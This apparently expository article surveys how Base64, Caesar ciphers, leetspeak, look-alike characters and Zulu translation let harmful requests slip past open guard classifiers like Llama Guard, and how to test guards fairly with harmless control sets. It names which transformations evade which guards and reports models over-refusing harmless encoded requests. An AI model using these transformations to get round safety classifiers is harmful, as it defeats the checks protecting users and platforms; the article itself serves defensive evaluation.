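# How ciphers, encodings, stylised text and low-resource languages evade open guard models

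## Open guard models and the transformations they face

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier that labels each user request or language model reply as safe or unsafe. It is separate from the main model, which writes the replies. An open guard has weights that anyone can download and run. Meta released Llama Guard, the best-known early example, in 2023, and IBM, Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team have since released their own.

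Open guards catch many harmful requests in plain English but do much worse when someone changes the form of a request without changing its meaning. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports that unsafe prompts got past Llama Guard when they were encoded in Base64, encrypted with the Caesar cipher or translated into Zulu. This weakness matters most to small developers, who cannot install the classifiers that the leading AI companies build around their own models.

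### What goes in and what comes out

To use Llama Guard 4, an application fills in a prompt template, which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* prints in full. The template starts with an instruction to check for unsafe content, followed by a numbered list of harm categories, from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (abuse of code interpreters), and then the conversation. It ends with an instruction to judge only the last message. The guard is also a language model, and it replies with "safe", or with "unsafe" and the codes of the violated categories on a second line.

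*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) treats an unsafe verdict as a triage signal that the surrounding application uses to decide whether to block, refuse or rewrite the message.

An application can place the guard before the main model, after it, or both. Input screening judges only the user's request and can stop it before the main model runs. Output screening judges the reply, though Llama Guard also needs the request for context. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, output screening gives the main model a chance to answer a bad request harmlessly, so the guard blocks the reply only if the reply itself is unsafe. In Meta's internal tests, input screening reduced safety violations more than output screening did, but it also raised the refusal rate more. Most guards wait for the complete reply, but the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a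 streaming version that checks each token, or word fragment, as the main model produces it.

Guards also differ in where the harm policy comes from. Developers of a traditional classifier label thousands of examples according to a policy, and the classifier learns an approximation of that policy from the labels without receiving the policy itself. Llama Guard receives a list of categories in its prompt, though it was trained on a particular list. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer writes the whole policy and supplies it with each item, and the model reasons through it before giving a conclusion. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning takes time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate.

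### The main open guards

Most open guards are small general-purpose language models that their developers fine-tuned on examples of harmful and harmless text. The table lists the content guards that appear repeatedly in research on evasion.

| Guard | Developer | Parameters | Base model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 1B, 8B | Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1 | 14 harm categories, eight languages |
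| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12B | Llama 4 Scout | The same categories, for text and images |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen Team | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Qwen3 | 119 languages and dialects |
| PolyGuard | Academic team | 0.5B, 7B, 8B | Qwen2.5, Ministral | 17 languages |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 2B, 8B | Granite | Built-in or custom criteria, English only |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma 2 | Fixed harm categories |
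| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | NVIDIA | 8B | Llama 3.1 | 23 categories, nine languages |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 4B | Gemma 3 | 12 languages, optional custom policy |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20B, 120B | gpt-oss | Any policy the developer writes |

Open guard models give different kinds of verdict. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context, and the developer chooses whether to count it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard trained to label the request and the reply separately and to record whether the main model refused. According to IBM, Granite Guardian gives a yes or no on one criterion at a time, such as violence or profanity. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* presents version 4.1 as a direct replacement for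 the 8B guard used in the examples in IBM's guide. NVIDIA still offers its 8B guard, and its *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a smaller, newer one that accepts the developer's own policy.

The coverage column should be read with some caution. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English make up nearly half of its training data. Meta tells developers in its documentation to write prompts for Llama Guard 4 in English, but the model card includes results for seven other languages. Sources also disagree about custom categories. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists Llama Guard 3 and 4 as not supporting them, yet Meta invites developers to edit the category descriptions in the prompt. Both are probably right, because the template accepts a new category but a guard trained on the old ones may not apply it well.

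Some detectors look specifically for jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an instruction crafted to override a model's safety training. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in outside material, such as a web page, that an application feeds to the model. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two tiny detectors of this kind, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Each takes a string of text, without a policy, and labels it "benign" or "malicious". In Meta's examples, "Hello, world!" gets a jailbreak score of 0.001, and a request that begins by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions gets 1.000. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) packages Prompt Guard 2 with a tool that audits the reasoning of AI agents and another that scans the code they write.

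PIGuard, another detector, began as the model in *InjecGuard* (2024), which addresses the false alarms such detectors raise. Its developers chose 113 words that appear far more often in known attacks than in ordinary prompts, then had language models write harmless sentences containing them. A detector that has learned only the vocabulary of attacks will flag those sentences.

Content guards check for harmful subjects, while jailbreak detectors check for signs of an attack. A harmful request in Base64 may show neither, because the encoding hides the harmful words and the request doesn't have to tell the model to ignore its instructions.

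### Who runs open guards, and why

Download counts give a rough idea of use. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) compared 13 guards and counted their downloads up to February 2025 from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. Meta's Llama Guard series accounted for 87% of the total, and Llama Guard 3 8B alone for 56%, or about 1.26 million downloads. Bassani and Sanchez infer from this that several deployed systems rely on the series. However, downloads don't measure deployment directly, and the count predates Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4. Developers have still continued to build around the older models. In *Llama Guard*, Mozilla.ai documents a ready-made wrapper for Llama Guard 3 and deliberately leaves out version 4.

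OpenAI names some likely users of its guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that Discord, SafetyKit, Tomoro and ROOST tested the model before release, and that ROOST aims to build shared safety tools so that smaller platforms don't have to start from scratch.

Speed is the clearest reason to choose a small guard. The alternative is a generalist supervisor, a general-purpose language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) timed both kinds in *BELLS-O*. On ordinary harmful and harmless requests, the best of each kind detected harmful requests about equally well, but the specialised guards were typically about five times as fast. Qwen3Guard 8B took 0.19 seconds per request and the generalist gpt-oss-120b took 0.72. Part of the difference comes from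 network delay, which isn't included in the timings of locally run guards. Among systems reached over the internet, the specialised ones were about three times as fast.

The saving from using an open guard model depends on having enough traffic to keep a rented processor busy. When requests arrived one at a time, Qwen3Guard 8B cost Waibl and colleagues about 13 cents per thousand, against 3 cents for a small general-purpose model from Mistral. Processing requests in batches cut the guard's cost to less than half a cent per thousand.

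Privacy is another reason, since a guard on the developer's own hardware sends no conversations to an outside company. Meta still recommends the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 for edge devices such as phones.

Some AI companies use safeguards that outside developers cannot install. Anthropic trains Constitutional Classifiers to protect its own models, and Waibl and colleagues had to leave them out of their comparison because third parties cannot add them to their own systems. OpenAI runs an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and in some recent launches devoted as much as 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning. It describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of the same approach. A small company can download that model but is unlikely to have comparable computing power.

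### Four families of transformation

A transformation changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning. Role-play, flattery and invented emergencies don't count, because they add new content to the request. Most of the research covers four families of transformation, and the sentence "The dog is asleep" can illustrate all of them.

| Family | Example | "The dog is asleep" |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Base64 | `VGhlIGRvZyBpcyBhc2xlZXA=` |
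| Cipher | Caesar, shift of 13 | `Gur qbt vf nfyrrc` |
| Stylised text | Leetspeak | `7h3 d0g 15 45l33p` |
| Low-resource language | Zulu | Inja ilele |

An encoding rewrites text by a public rule, so anyone can reverse it without a secret key. Base64, which computers use to send files through channels built for text, turns every three bytes into four characters from a fixed set of 64. A cipher substitutes or rearranges characters, often with a key. In the Caesar cipher, the key is the number of places each letter moves along the alphabet. Researchers draw the line between encodings and ciphers in different places. Bassani and Sanchez count Morse code and numerical character codes as ciphers, though both follow public rules and use no key.

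Stylised text stays closer to ordinary writing. Leetspeak swaps letters for digits that resemble them. Other styles drop vowels, put spaces between letters, or draw each letter out of keyboard characters (ASCII art). Oblakov and colleagues, who work on Russian, add informal rewording and text typed with the wrong keyboard layout.

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models. Zulu is the usual example. Text translated into Zulu is ordinary writing that a Zulu speaker can read easily. Waibl and colleagues did not test translations into widely used languages, reasoning that safety training already covers those languages heavily.

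### When an evasion matters

A transformed request is dangerous only if the guard fails to flag it and the main model can still interpret it. The application can block a flagged request, and a main model that cannot interpret the text will give the user a useless answer.

These conditions are hard to meet together, because text that is hard for the guard tends to be hard for the main model too. When Waibl and colleagues used a large language model to translate 720 prompts into low-resource languages for their test set, 74 of the translations failed their quality check even after five attempts. They attributed the failures to models being less capable in such languages, which is also why translating a prompt can help it evade a guard.

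For the best-known ciphers, though, the attacker has the advantage. Bassani and Sanchez chose ciphers that probably appeared in most language models' training data, and the guards they tested could not decode the messages. They did not test general-purpose models, but rely on earlier work by Yuan and colleagues (2024) for the claim that those models can.

That division of labour is common, and it affects how to read the results. Waibl and colleagues likewise test whether a guard catches a transformed request, but not whether a main model would have answered it. If a guard misses 60% of encoded requests, those requests reach the main model, which will fail to interpret some and refuse others because of its safety training. An output guard may catch some of the rest, especially when the main model replies in plain language.

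### Detection rate, false-positive rate and F1

Suppose a guard flags 80 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones. Bassani and Sanchez also used 100 requests of each kind.

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. If a guard flags 80 of 100 harmful items and 10 of 100 harmless ones, its detection rate is 80%, its false-negative rate is 20% and its false-positive rate is 10%.

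F1 combines detection with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful. The guard raised 90 flags and 80 were correct, so precision is 80/90, or about 89%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

With these figures it comes to about 84%.

Unlike the other two rates, F1 depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless requests in the test set. If the same guard receives 1,000 harmless requests instead of 100, it will wrongly flag 100 of them. Precision then drops to 80/180, or 44%, and F1 drops to 57%. Researchers also compute F1 in more than one way. Oblakov and colleagues use three versions in a single paper and warn that they are not interchangeable.

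A guard model's score also depends on the policy it applies. Switching Qwen3Guard 8B from strict to loose mode raises its F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat, a test set of real chatbot queries, but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis, another test set. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 has a detection rate of 69%, a false-positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% on English replies in an in-house test of the harm categories the model was built to recognise.

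## Why a guard misses what the main model understands

Llama Guard 3 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, so a developer can easily run a guard and a main model from the same family. The guard may still fail to flag a Base64 request that a larger model in that family can read and answer. The problem starts with how both models take in text.

### Tokenisation

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, and the language model receives a number for each token instead of the letters. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while strings that were rare in the sample stay split into several tokens.

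The table shows roughly what happens to "The dog is asleep". The splits are illustrative, because each tokeniser has its own vocabulary.

| Form | Possible split | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | `The · dog · is · asleep` | 4 |
| Caesar, shift of 13 | `G · ur · q · bt · v · f · n · fy · rr · c` | 10 |
| Leetspeak | `7 · h · 3 · d · 0 · g · 15 · 45 · l · 33 · p` | 11 |
| Base64 | `VG · hl · IG · Rv · Zy · Bp · cy · Bh · c · 2 · xl · ZX · A · =` | 14 |

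In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) ran two passages from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech through GPT-4o's tokeniser. The 613 characters became 128 tokens in plain text and 294 after a Caesar shift of three. The average token shrank from 4.8 characters to 2.1, and they use that drop to filter out encoded text.

Short tokens carry little meaning by themselves. In a model's training data, "asleep" appears in many sentences about beds and tired children, while "fy" appears in all sorts of unrelated strings. To recover the sentence about the dog from the cipher, the network has to work out which letters each token contains, shift them back and reassemble the words.

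A guard also can't learn a single Base64 spelling for each dangerous word, because Base64 encodes text in groups of three characters, so the code for a word depends on where it falls in the sentence. On its own, "dog" becomes `ZG9n`, but in the encoded sentence above it straddles two groups and becomes part of `IGRvZyBp`.

Fine splitting can't be the whole explanation, though, since the main model gets equally small pieces. Guards can also handle some finely split text. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open guards, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard, which is built on Mistral 7B. They gave the guards 100 harmful requests in plain English and in 19 transformed versions. In plain English, the guards blocked 98 and 99 of the harmful requests, though they also blocked 23 and 45 of 100 harmless requests on matching topics. When invisible characters scattered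 through the text broke up ordinary tokens, the guards still blocked 83 and 71 of the harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues tested WildGuard and Llama Guard on requests written in twelve ciphers and encodings, including Base64, Morse code and several Caesar shifts. WildGuard blocked no requests. Llama Guard blocked 2 out of 100 under ROT13, which is the Caesar cipher with a shift of 13, and none under the other eleven.

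The guards also differed on fullwidth letters, the wide Latin characters used in East Asian typesetting. Llama Guard blocked 85 harmful requests written in them, while WildGuard blocked none. Zhang and colleagues compared only two guards, so they couldn't tell whether the underlying model, the safety data or the training method caused the difference.

### Training data

Guards are trained mostly on plain text in a few languages, and even Qwen3Guard's training data is weighted heavily toward English and Chinese. *TrajGuard* (2026) attributes Llama Guard 3's failures on ciphers to the encoded prompts being unlike anything in its training data.

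*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the general problem mismatched generalisation. AI companies first train a model on a huge, varied body of text, then train it to refuse harmful requests using a much smaller and more uniform set of examples. The model picks up abilities in the first stage that the refusal training does not cover. For example, it may learn to follow instructions in Base64 without ever seeing a refusal of a Base64 request.

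Wei and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date, but their results show the pattern clearly. They took 32 harmful prompts and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of them in plain text and 34% in the main Base64 test, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 went from 0% to 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three, stayed at 3% because it couldn't read the Base64 prompts. 91% of its replies to them were unclear, and it couldn't handle a harmless Base64 request either.

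They concluded from this that some vulnerabilities appear only once a model is capable enough. GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow instructions in ROT13, and they suggested that GPT-5 might be able to. *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, by Long, Peng and colleagues, still finds that safety training often fails outside the linguistic formats it covered.

Wei and colleagues were writing mainly about safety training inside a single model. Applying their idea to guards takes care, because most open guards also began as general-purpose models and may have kept some ability to decode. An encoded request could get past such a guard either because the guard doesn't recover its meaning or because it does but hasn't learned to classify that kind of text as unsafe.

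Zhang and colleagues tried to tell these failures apart by examining the guards' internal activations. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes these activations as input, to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain text, then applied it to transformed requests without retraining. If the probe could still separate them, the harmful meaning had probably survived the transformation.

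For text with invisible characters, the probe sometimes detected the meaning of a harmful request that the guard still labelled "safe". This happened for about 8 of 100 harmful requests with Llama Guard and 7 with WildGuard. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the guard could have used it to reach its verdict.

Zhang and colleagues now list the ciphers as unmeasured. In their first analysis, the probe seemed to detect harmful content in 77 of 100 requests that Llama Guard had let through when they were encoded with one Caesar shift. But Llama 3.1 8B, the model Llama Guard is built on, couldn't decode that cipher at all, so they concluded that the probe was reacting to surface features of the text.

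If a guard can already read a transformed text, training on more labelled examples should correct its verdict. Otherwise, a developer has to train it to decode the text or put a decoder in front of it.

### One verdict token

Most open guards have between 0.5 and 12 billion parameters, and they usually give their decision as a single token. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each have 32 layers in which to undo the encoding, recognise the request and judge it.

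A main model can decode a message gradually, writing a few letters at a time and using everything it has written as input for the next step. A reasoning model can do this before it starts its answer. Among the guards in the earlier table, gpt-oss-safeguard can do this too.

However, room to write doesn't help a model that can't decode the text. Zhang and colleagues couldn't ask the guards to decode anything, because the guards' prompt formats allow only classification. They instead gave the underlying models up to 256 tokens to write out the hidden text. Llama 3.1 8B failed every time on 12 of the 19 transformations, and Mistral 7B failed every time on 14. Unless the safety fine-tuning somehow taught the guards to decode these transformations, they would have missed the requests even with room to write.

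A guard could still block a text because it looks encoded, without decoding it. Zhang and colleagues found little evidence that either guard does this, and a guard that did would be unlikely to score zero on Base64.

Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", the idea that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They pointed out that a filter unable to decode Base64 can't recognise a harmful request written in it. But a guard as capable as the main model would lose most of a small guard's speed. According to Zhang and colleagues, other researchers have already exploited the gap in capability between guard and main model against four production systems and fourteen open guards.

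### Combining the guard and the main model

For an application with a guard on the input, the risk from a harmful request is:

P(harmful answer) = P(guard misses) × P(main model understands and complies, given a miss)

Suppose a guard misses 10% of harmful requests in plain text and 95% in Base64 (all numbers here are invented). A weak main model understands 5% of the Base64 requests that reach it and complies with 40% of those it understands. A strong main model understands 95%, but complies with 10% of those because it has better safety training. Both main models understand every plain-text request.

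| Main model | Form of request | Guard misses | Model understands | Complies if it understands | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Plain text | 10% | 100% | 40% | 4.0% |
| Weak | Base64 | 95% | 5% | 40% | 1.9% |
| Strong | Plain text | 10% | 100% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Strong | Base64 | 95% | 95% | 10% | 9.0% |

With the weak model, switching to Base64 cuts the attacker's success by more than half, even though the guard has almost stopped working. With the strong model, it raises success ninefold. The table may understate the attacker's success with the strong model, because it assumes that the model refuses Base64 requests as reliably as plain ones. Mismatched generalisation is a reason to doubt that assumption.

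The words "given a miss" matter because guards and main models tend to have trouble with the same texts. Suppose half of all transformed requests are lightly respelled and half are heavily encoded. The guard catches all the respelled requests and none of the encoded ones, and the main model can read and would answer only the respelled ones. The guard misses 50% of requests and the model understands 50%, and multiplying those averages would give a risk of 25%. The real risk is zero, because the model can't read any of the requests the guard misses.

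An output guard would add a third term, the chance that it misses the harmful reply.

### What small open models can read

Tests of jailbreaks usually report how often a model gives a harmful answer. That rate doesn't show whether the model refused the other requests or failed to understand them. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) separates these cases. Maddula tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests, in plain text and six altered forms. Simple rules and a judge model sorted the replies into harmful compliance, safe responses, comprehension failures and replies too garbled to classify.

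The models complied with 22.9% of the requests in plain text and misunderstood almost none. In Base64 they complied with 2 out of 1,500, or 0.13%, and misunderstood 65.6%. Maddula also followed the 343 cases in which a model had complied in plain text. In Base64, the same cases produced 299 comprehension failures, only 34 safe responses and 10 unclassifiable responses.

Mistral 7B, the most extreme example, complied with 91% of the plain requests and none of the Base64 ones. It answered one encoded request with a recipe for tomato sauce. A test that counted only harmful answers would have given it a perfect score on Base64.

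The exact percentages may be imprecise for two reasons. Maddula ran compressed, 4-bit versions of the models, which may have weakened their ability to decode. A human annotator who checked a sample also counted somewhat fewer comprehension failures than the judge model did.

Larger open models do a little better with Base64 but not with ROT13. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried both on Llama 3.1 8B and on the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. They left ROT13 out of their results because none of the three models could decode it, and left Llama out of the Base64 test because it couldn't decode that either. About a fifth of each Qwen model's replies to harmful Base64 requests scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, so Base64 was starting to work as an attack by 14 billion parameters.

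Without a check of this kind, a low attack rate is hard to interpret. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters before and after a new form of safety training. Even before the training, harmful requests in ROT13 never succeeded, and those in Base64 succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. Yet six other attacks often worked on the same models before the training, succeeding on average 47.5% of the time against Gemma 2 9B and 28.5% against Qwen2.5 14B.

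Models with such weak refusals were probably almost perfectly safe against two simple encodings only because they couldn't read them, though Coalson and Hong didn't test that. Their training method left the models at or near zero on both encodings, but there was so little room for improvement that we can tell almost nothing from the result about how well the method would protect a model that can decode.

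The 1.5% figure was for Qwen2.5 14B, one of the two Qwen models that Orgad and colleagues found produced harmful replies much more often. The two teams used different prompts and different judges, and a score of 0.3 is a low threshold for harm, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

A refusal doesn't prove that a model understood the request. Maddula counts short refusals as safe, but acknowledges that they don't show whether the model recovered the request. This procedure counted only 27% of Llama 3.1 8B's Base64 replies as comprehension failures and nearly all the rest as safe, although Orgad and colleagues found that the model can't decode Base64. The model was probably refusing text it couldn't read. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in Mistral 7B, which refused all 100 harmful and all 100 harmless requests written in a Unicode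 bold alphabet it couldn't read.

A model's ability to decode a cipher seems to depend on its training as well as its size. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that researchers couldn't get Llama 3.3 70B or the much larger DeepSeek-R1 to write legible ROT13, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku could write it. This is indirect evidence, because writing a cipher is a different task from reading one.

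All of these open models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4 could already follow Base64 instructions in 2023. A developer who replaces a small open model with a current frontier model should assume that the new model can read encoded text that the old one couldn't. The guard will miss as many encoded requests as before, but the new model may give useful answers to far more of them.

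## Measuring detection without rewarding blanket refusal

Suppose a guard flags every message containing Base64 and nothing else. On a test of 100 harmful requests in Base64 and 100 harmless requests in plain English, it would have a 100% detection rate, a 0% false-positive rate and a perfect F1 score. But it would also flag "The dog is asleep" in Base64, so the test shows only that the guard can recognise Base64.

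A benign arm, which is a set of harmless requests put through the same transformation as the harmful ones, would expose blanket refusal. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on attacks that transform text, and nine included no harmless requests. Wei and colleagues used a single harmless control prompt. Only Handa and colleagues (2025) reported a false-positive rate on transformed text. They put 50 harmless prompts through five ciphers, and gpt-oss-20b wrongly treated up to 40% of them as unsafe. Tests of defences can have the same gap. DecipherGuard's developers, for example, left their harmless prompts in plain text.

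### The harm gap

Zhang and colleagues ran the missing test on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are chat models, which answer or refuse requests, not guards. The prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Without the matching, a model could score well by refusing certain topics.

The main test replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look the same. In "The dog is asleep", this would change 10 of the 14 letters with no visible difference. A short template before each request announced the encoding. Another language model, gpt-5-mini, judged whether each reply was a refusal.

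The harm gap is the difference between two refusal rates:

harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on matched harmless requests

In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones, so its harm gap was 0.92 − 0.10 = +0.82. With look-alike characters, it refused 99 of 100 requests in both groups, so its harm gap was 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.00.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: harm gap | Look-alike: harmful refused | Look-alike: harmless refused | Look-alike: harm gap |
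|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | +0.82 | 99 | 99 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | +0.81 | 91 | 30 | +0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | +0.79 | 93 | 48 | +0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | +0.37 | 91 | 63 | +0.28 |

When requests were written with look-alike characters, the four models refused 91 to 99 of 100 harmful requests, barely more variation than four identical models would show by chance. Their refusals of harmless requests ranged from 30 to 99. Qwen2.5 still mostly refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, while Llama refused nearly everything. Testing only harmful requests would make all four models appear to handle look-alike characters well.

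Inability to read the text doesn't explain Llama's refusals. Zhang and colleagues also asked each model to write out the hidden request, and the four succeeded on 88% to 98% of the harmful ones. They did about as well on the harmless ones, except for Tülu 3, which succeeded on 78% of the harmless requests and 88% of the harmful ones.

Unlike F1, the harm gap doesn't depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless requests in the test. But it can't replace the two rates it is calculated from, because a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score zero.

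The benign arm can also reveal progress that the harmful requests don't show. Tülu 3's developers released versions of the model from three successive stages of safety and instruction training. Between the first version and the last, refusals of harmful look-alike requests fell from 99 to 94, which could be chance. Refusals of harmless ones fell from 79 to 48, raising the harm gap from +0.20 to +0.46. A test without harmless requests would have missed that improvement or even suggested that the model had become slightly less safe.

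### The template-only condition

An encoded prompt has different characters from a plain one and comes with a template that announces an encoding. Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by adding a third condition, in which the same template introduces a request in ordinary English. The table gives the harm gap in each condition, with the numbers of harmful and harmless requests refused in brackets. The figures come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.

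| Model | Plain text | Template only | Template and look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.83 (93, 10) | +0.16 (99, 83) | −0.01 (98, 99) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.82 (93, 11) | +0.80 (92, 12) | +0.55 (88, 33) |
| Tülu 3 8B | +0.80 (96, 16) | +0.52 (98, 46) | +0.43 (93, 50) |
| Mistral 7B | +0.36 (37, 1) | +0.48 (60, 12) | +0.27 (91, 64) |

The template lowered Llama's harm gap by 0.67, out of a total drop of 0.84. Llama refused 83 harmless requests in ordinary English because a sentence in front of them mentioned an encoding. The template had little effect on Qwen2.5, and nearly all of its loss came from the change in characters. Mistral's harm gap grew with the template, because it refused more harmful requests, then shrank when the characters changed.

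Without the template-only condition, a researcher would attribute Llama's refusals to the look-alike characters. A developer who then trained Llama on more look-alike text might fix little of the problem.

### Why the second encoding gave a different result

Zhang and colleagues looked for a second encoding to check the finding. Of the seven they considered, only look-alike characters and the Unicode mathematical bold alphabet gave usable results on more than one model. Models couldn't read some of the others, and often responded to the rest by repeating the encoded text.

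The result did not replicate with the bold alphabet. Llama refused 59 harmful and 41 harmless requests written in it, for a harm gap of +0.18. Qwen2.5 refused 86 harmful and 9 harmless requests, for a gap of +0.77, close to its plain-text score. Mistral couldn't read the alphabet, so its harm gap there isn't meaningful.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Llama's total loss of harm gap is specific to that combination of model and encoding. They haven't established why the two encodings differ. The measurement problem does generalise, since testing only harmful requests couldn't have revealed the harm gap in either encoding.

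Tülu 3's results show why the refusal rates behind the harm gap matter. In the run that compared the encodings, its gap was +0.42 with look-alike characters and +0.38 with bold letters. It refused 93 harmful requests and 51 harmless ones with look-alike characters, but only 44 harmful and 6 harmless ones with bold letters. The gaps are nearly equal, even though the model refused too many harmless requests in the first case and too few harmful ones in the second.

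### Errors that make a model look safer

Zhang and colleagues list twelve defects that they found in their own methods. By their count, six made models look safer than they were.

Two of the defects the study reports were missing comparisons. For the first weeks, refusals were measured only on encoded text, with no plain-text baseline. If a model refuses 99% of harmless encoded requests, encoding is a serious problem for it if it refuses 10% of harmless requests in plain text, but not if it already refuses 95% of them. The study also counts the lack of a benign arm (a set of harmless requests) as a defect, although attack benchmarks usually don't have one.

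The judge created another problem. Models often respond to an encoded request by copying it back, and the judge's instructions required it to count that as a refusal. When Zhang and colleagues gave the judge 1,500 replies containing only encoded text, it classified all of them as refusals. They therefore recalculated each harm gap without the copied replies and rejected any result that changed by more than its margin of error. Llama's result with look-alike characters changed by only 0.002.

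Two more errors made models seem unable to read text that they could read. The software recorded "not measured" as "did not decode", and the scoring rule rejected an otherwise correct decoding if a single word was wrong. Fixing the rule changed 328 results from failure to success.

The sixth was that Zhang and colleagues required the test for copied replies but had never applied it to their results on Tülu 3's training. When they did, it ruled out four of nine results, but none of the results for look-alike characters.

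They suspect that such errors tend to survive because a broken safety test usually shows no successful attacks, which gives no one a reason to look for a bug. One of their defects had the opposite effect. A judge meant to detect successful jailbreaks flagged 61% to 70% of replies to harmless plain requests, so they published refusal rates but no attack success rates.

They also set every threshold using the same 200 prompts on which they report results. The collapse in Llama's harm gap is too large for this reuse to explain easily, but the smaller differences need to be tested on new prompts.

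### The same problem in guards

We can't infer how guards behave from results on chat models. A chat model may refuse a prompt it can't interpret or a task it tends to avoid, while a guard only has to return a label. But the same team has also tested guards with harmless prompts included, and some guards do detect more harmful prompts while wrongly flagging more harmless ones.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caught 85 of 100 harmful requests in fullwidth letters but also flagged 53 of the harmless ones. Its harm gap was +0.32, down from +0.75 in plain text. For WildGuard, the detection rate alone could exaggerate the effect of look-alike characters. It fell from 99% to 75%, but the guard also flagged far fewer harmless requests, so its harm gap barely changed, from +0.54 to +0.52. WildGuard had become less strict overall without getting much worse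 at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five guards on requests placed inside a program-code template. Four of the guards missed many more harmful requests than they did without it. Llama Guard 3 still caught 94%, the same share as in plain text, but its false-positive rate rose from 10% to 61%, so its harm gap fell from +0.84 to +0.33.

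Even a single suspicious word can make a guard flag a harmless sentence, though guards vary widely in how they respond to such wording. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on harmless sentences from *InjecGuard* that contain attack vocabulary. IBM's Granite guard wrongly flagged 1.8% of sentences with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 1% even with three.

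### What a guard test needs

These results suggest five requirements for testing a guard on transformed text.

| Requirement | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Harmless requests on matching topics, in the same transformation | Crediting a guard that flags everything encoded |
| Both sets of requests in plain text | Blaming the transformation for a guard that was already too strict or too lax |
| Both sets in plain text inside the attack's template | Blaming the characters for a reaction to the template |
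| A check that the main model can read the transformed text | Treating misses as dangerous when the main model can't use the request |
| Intervals on both rates and on the harm gap | Ranking guards by differences that could be chance |

The third requirement applies only if the attack has a template. A Zulu translation usually needs none, so the plain-text comparison is enough.

For the fourth, the tester should ask the application's main model to write out the hidden text, for both harmless and harmful requests. Coalson and Hong's near-zero attack rates on Base64 show why this check matters. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measures detection separately for harmful requests that the main model answers. Each of four guards caught a smaller share of these than of the requests the model refused, so an overall detection rate can overstate how much protection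 a guard adds.

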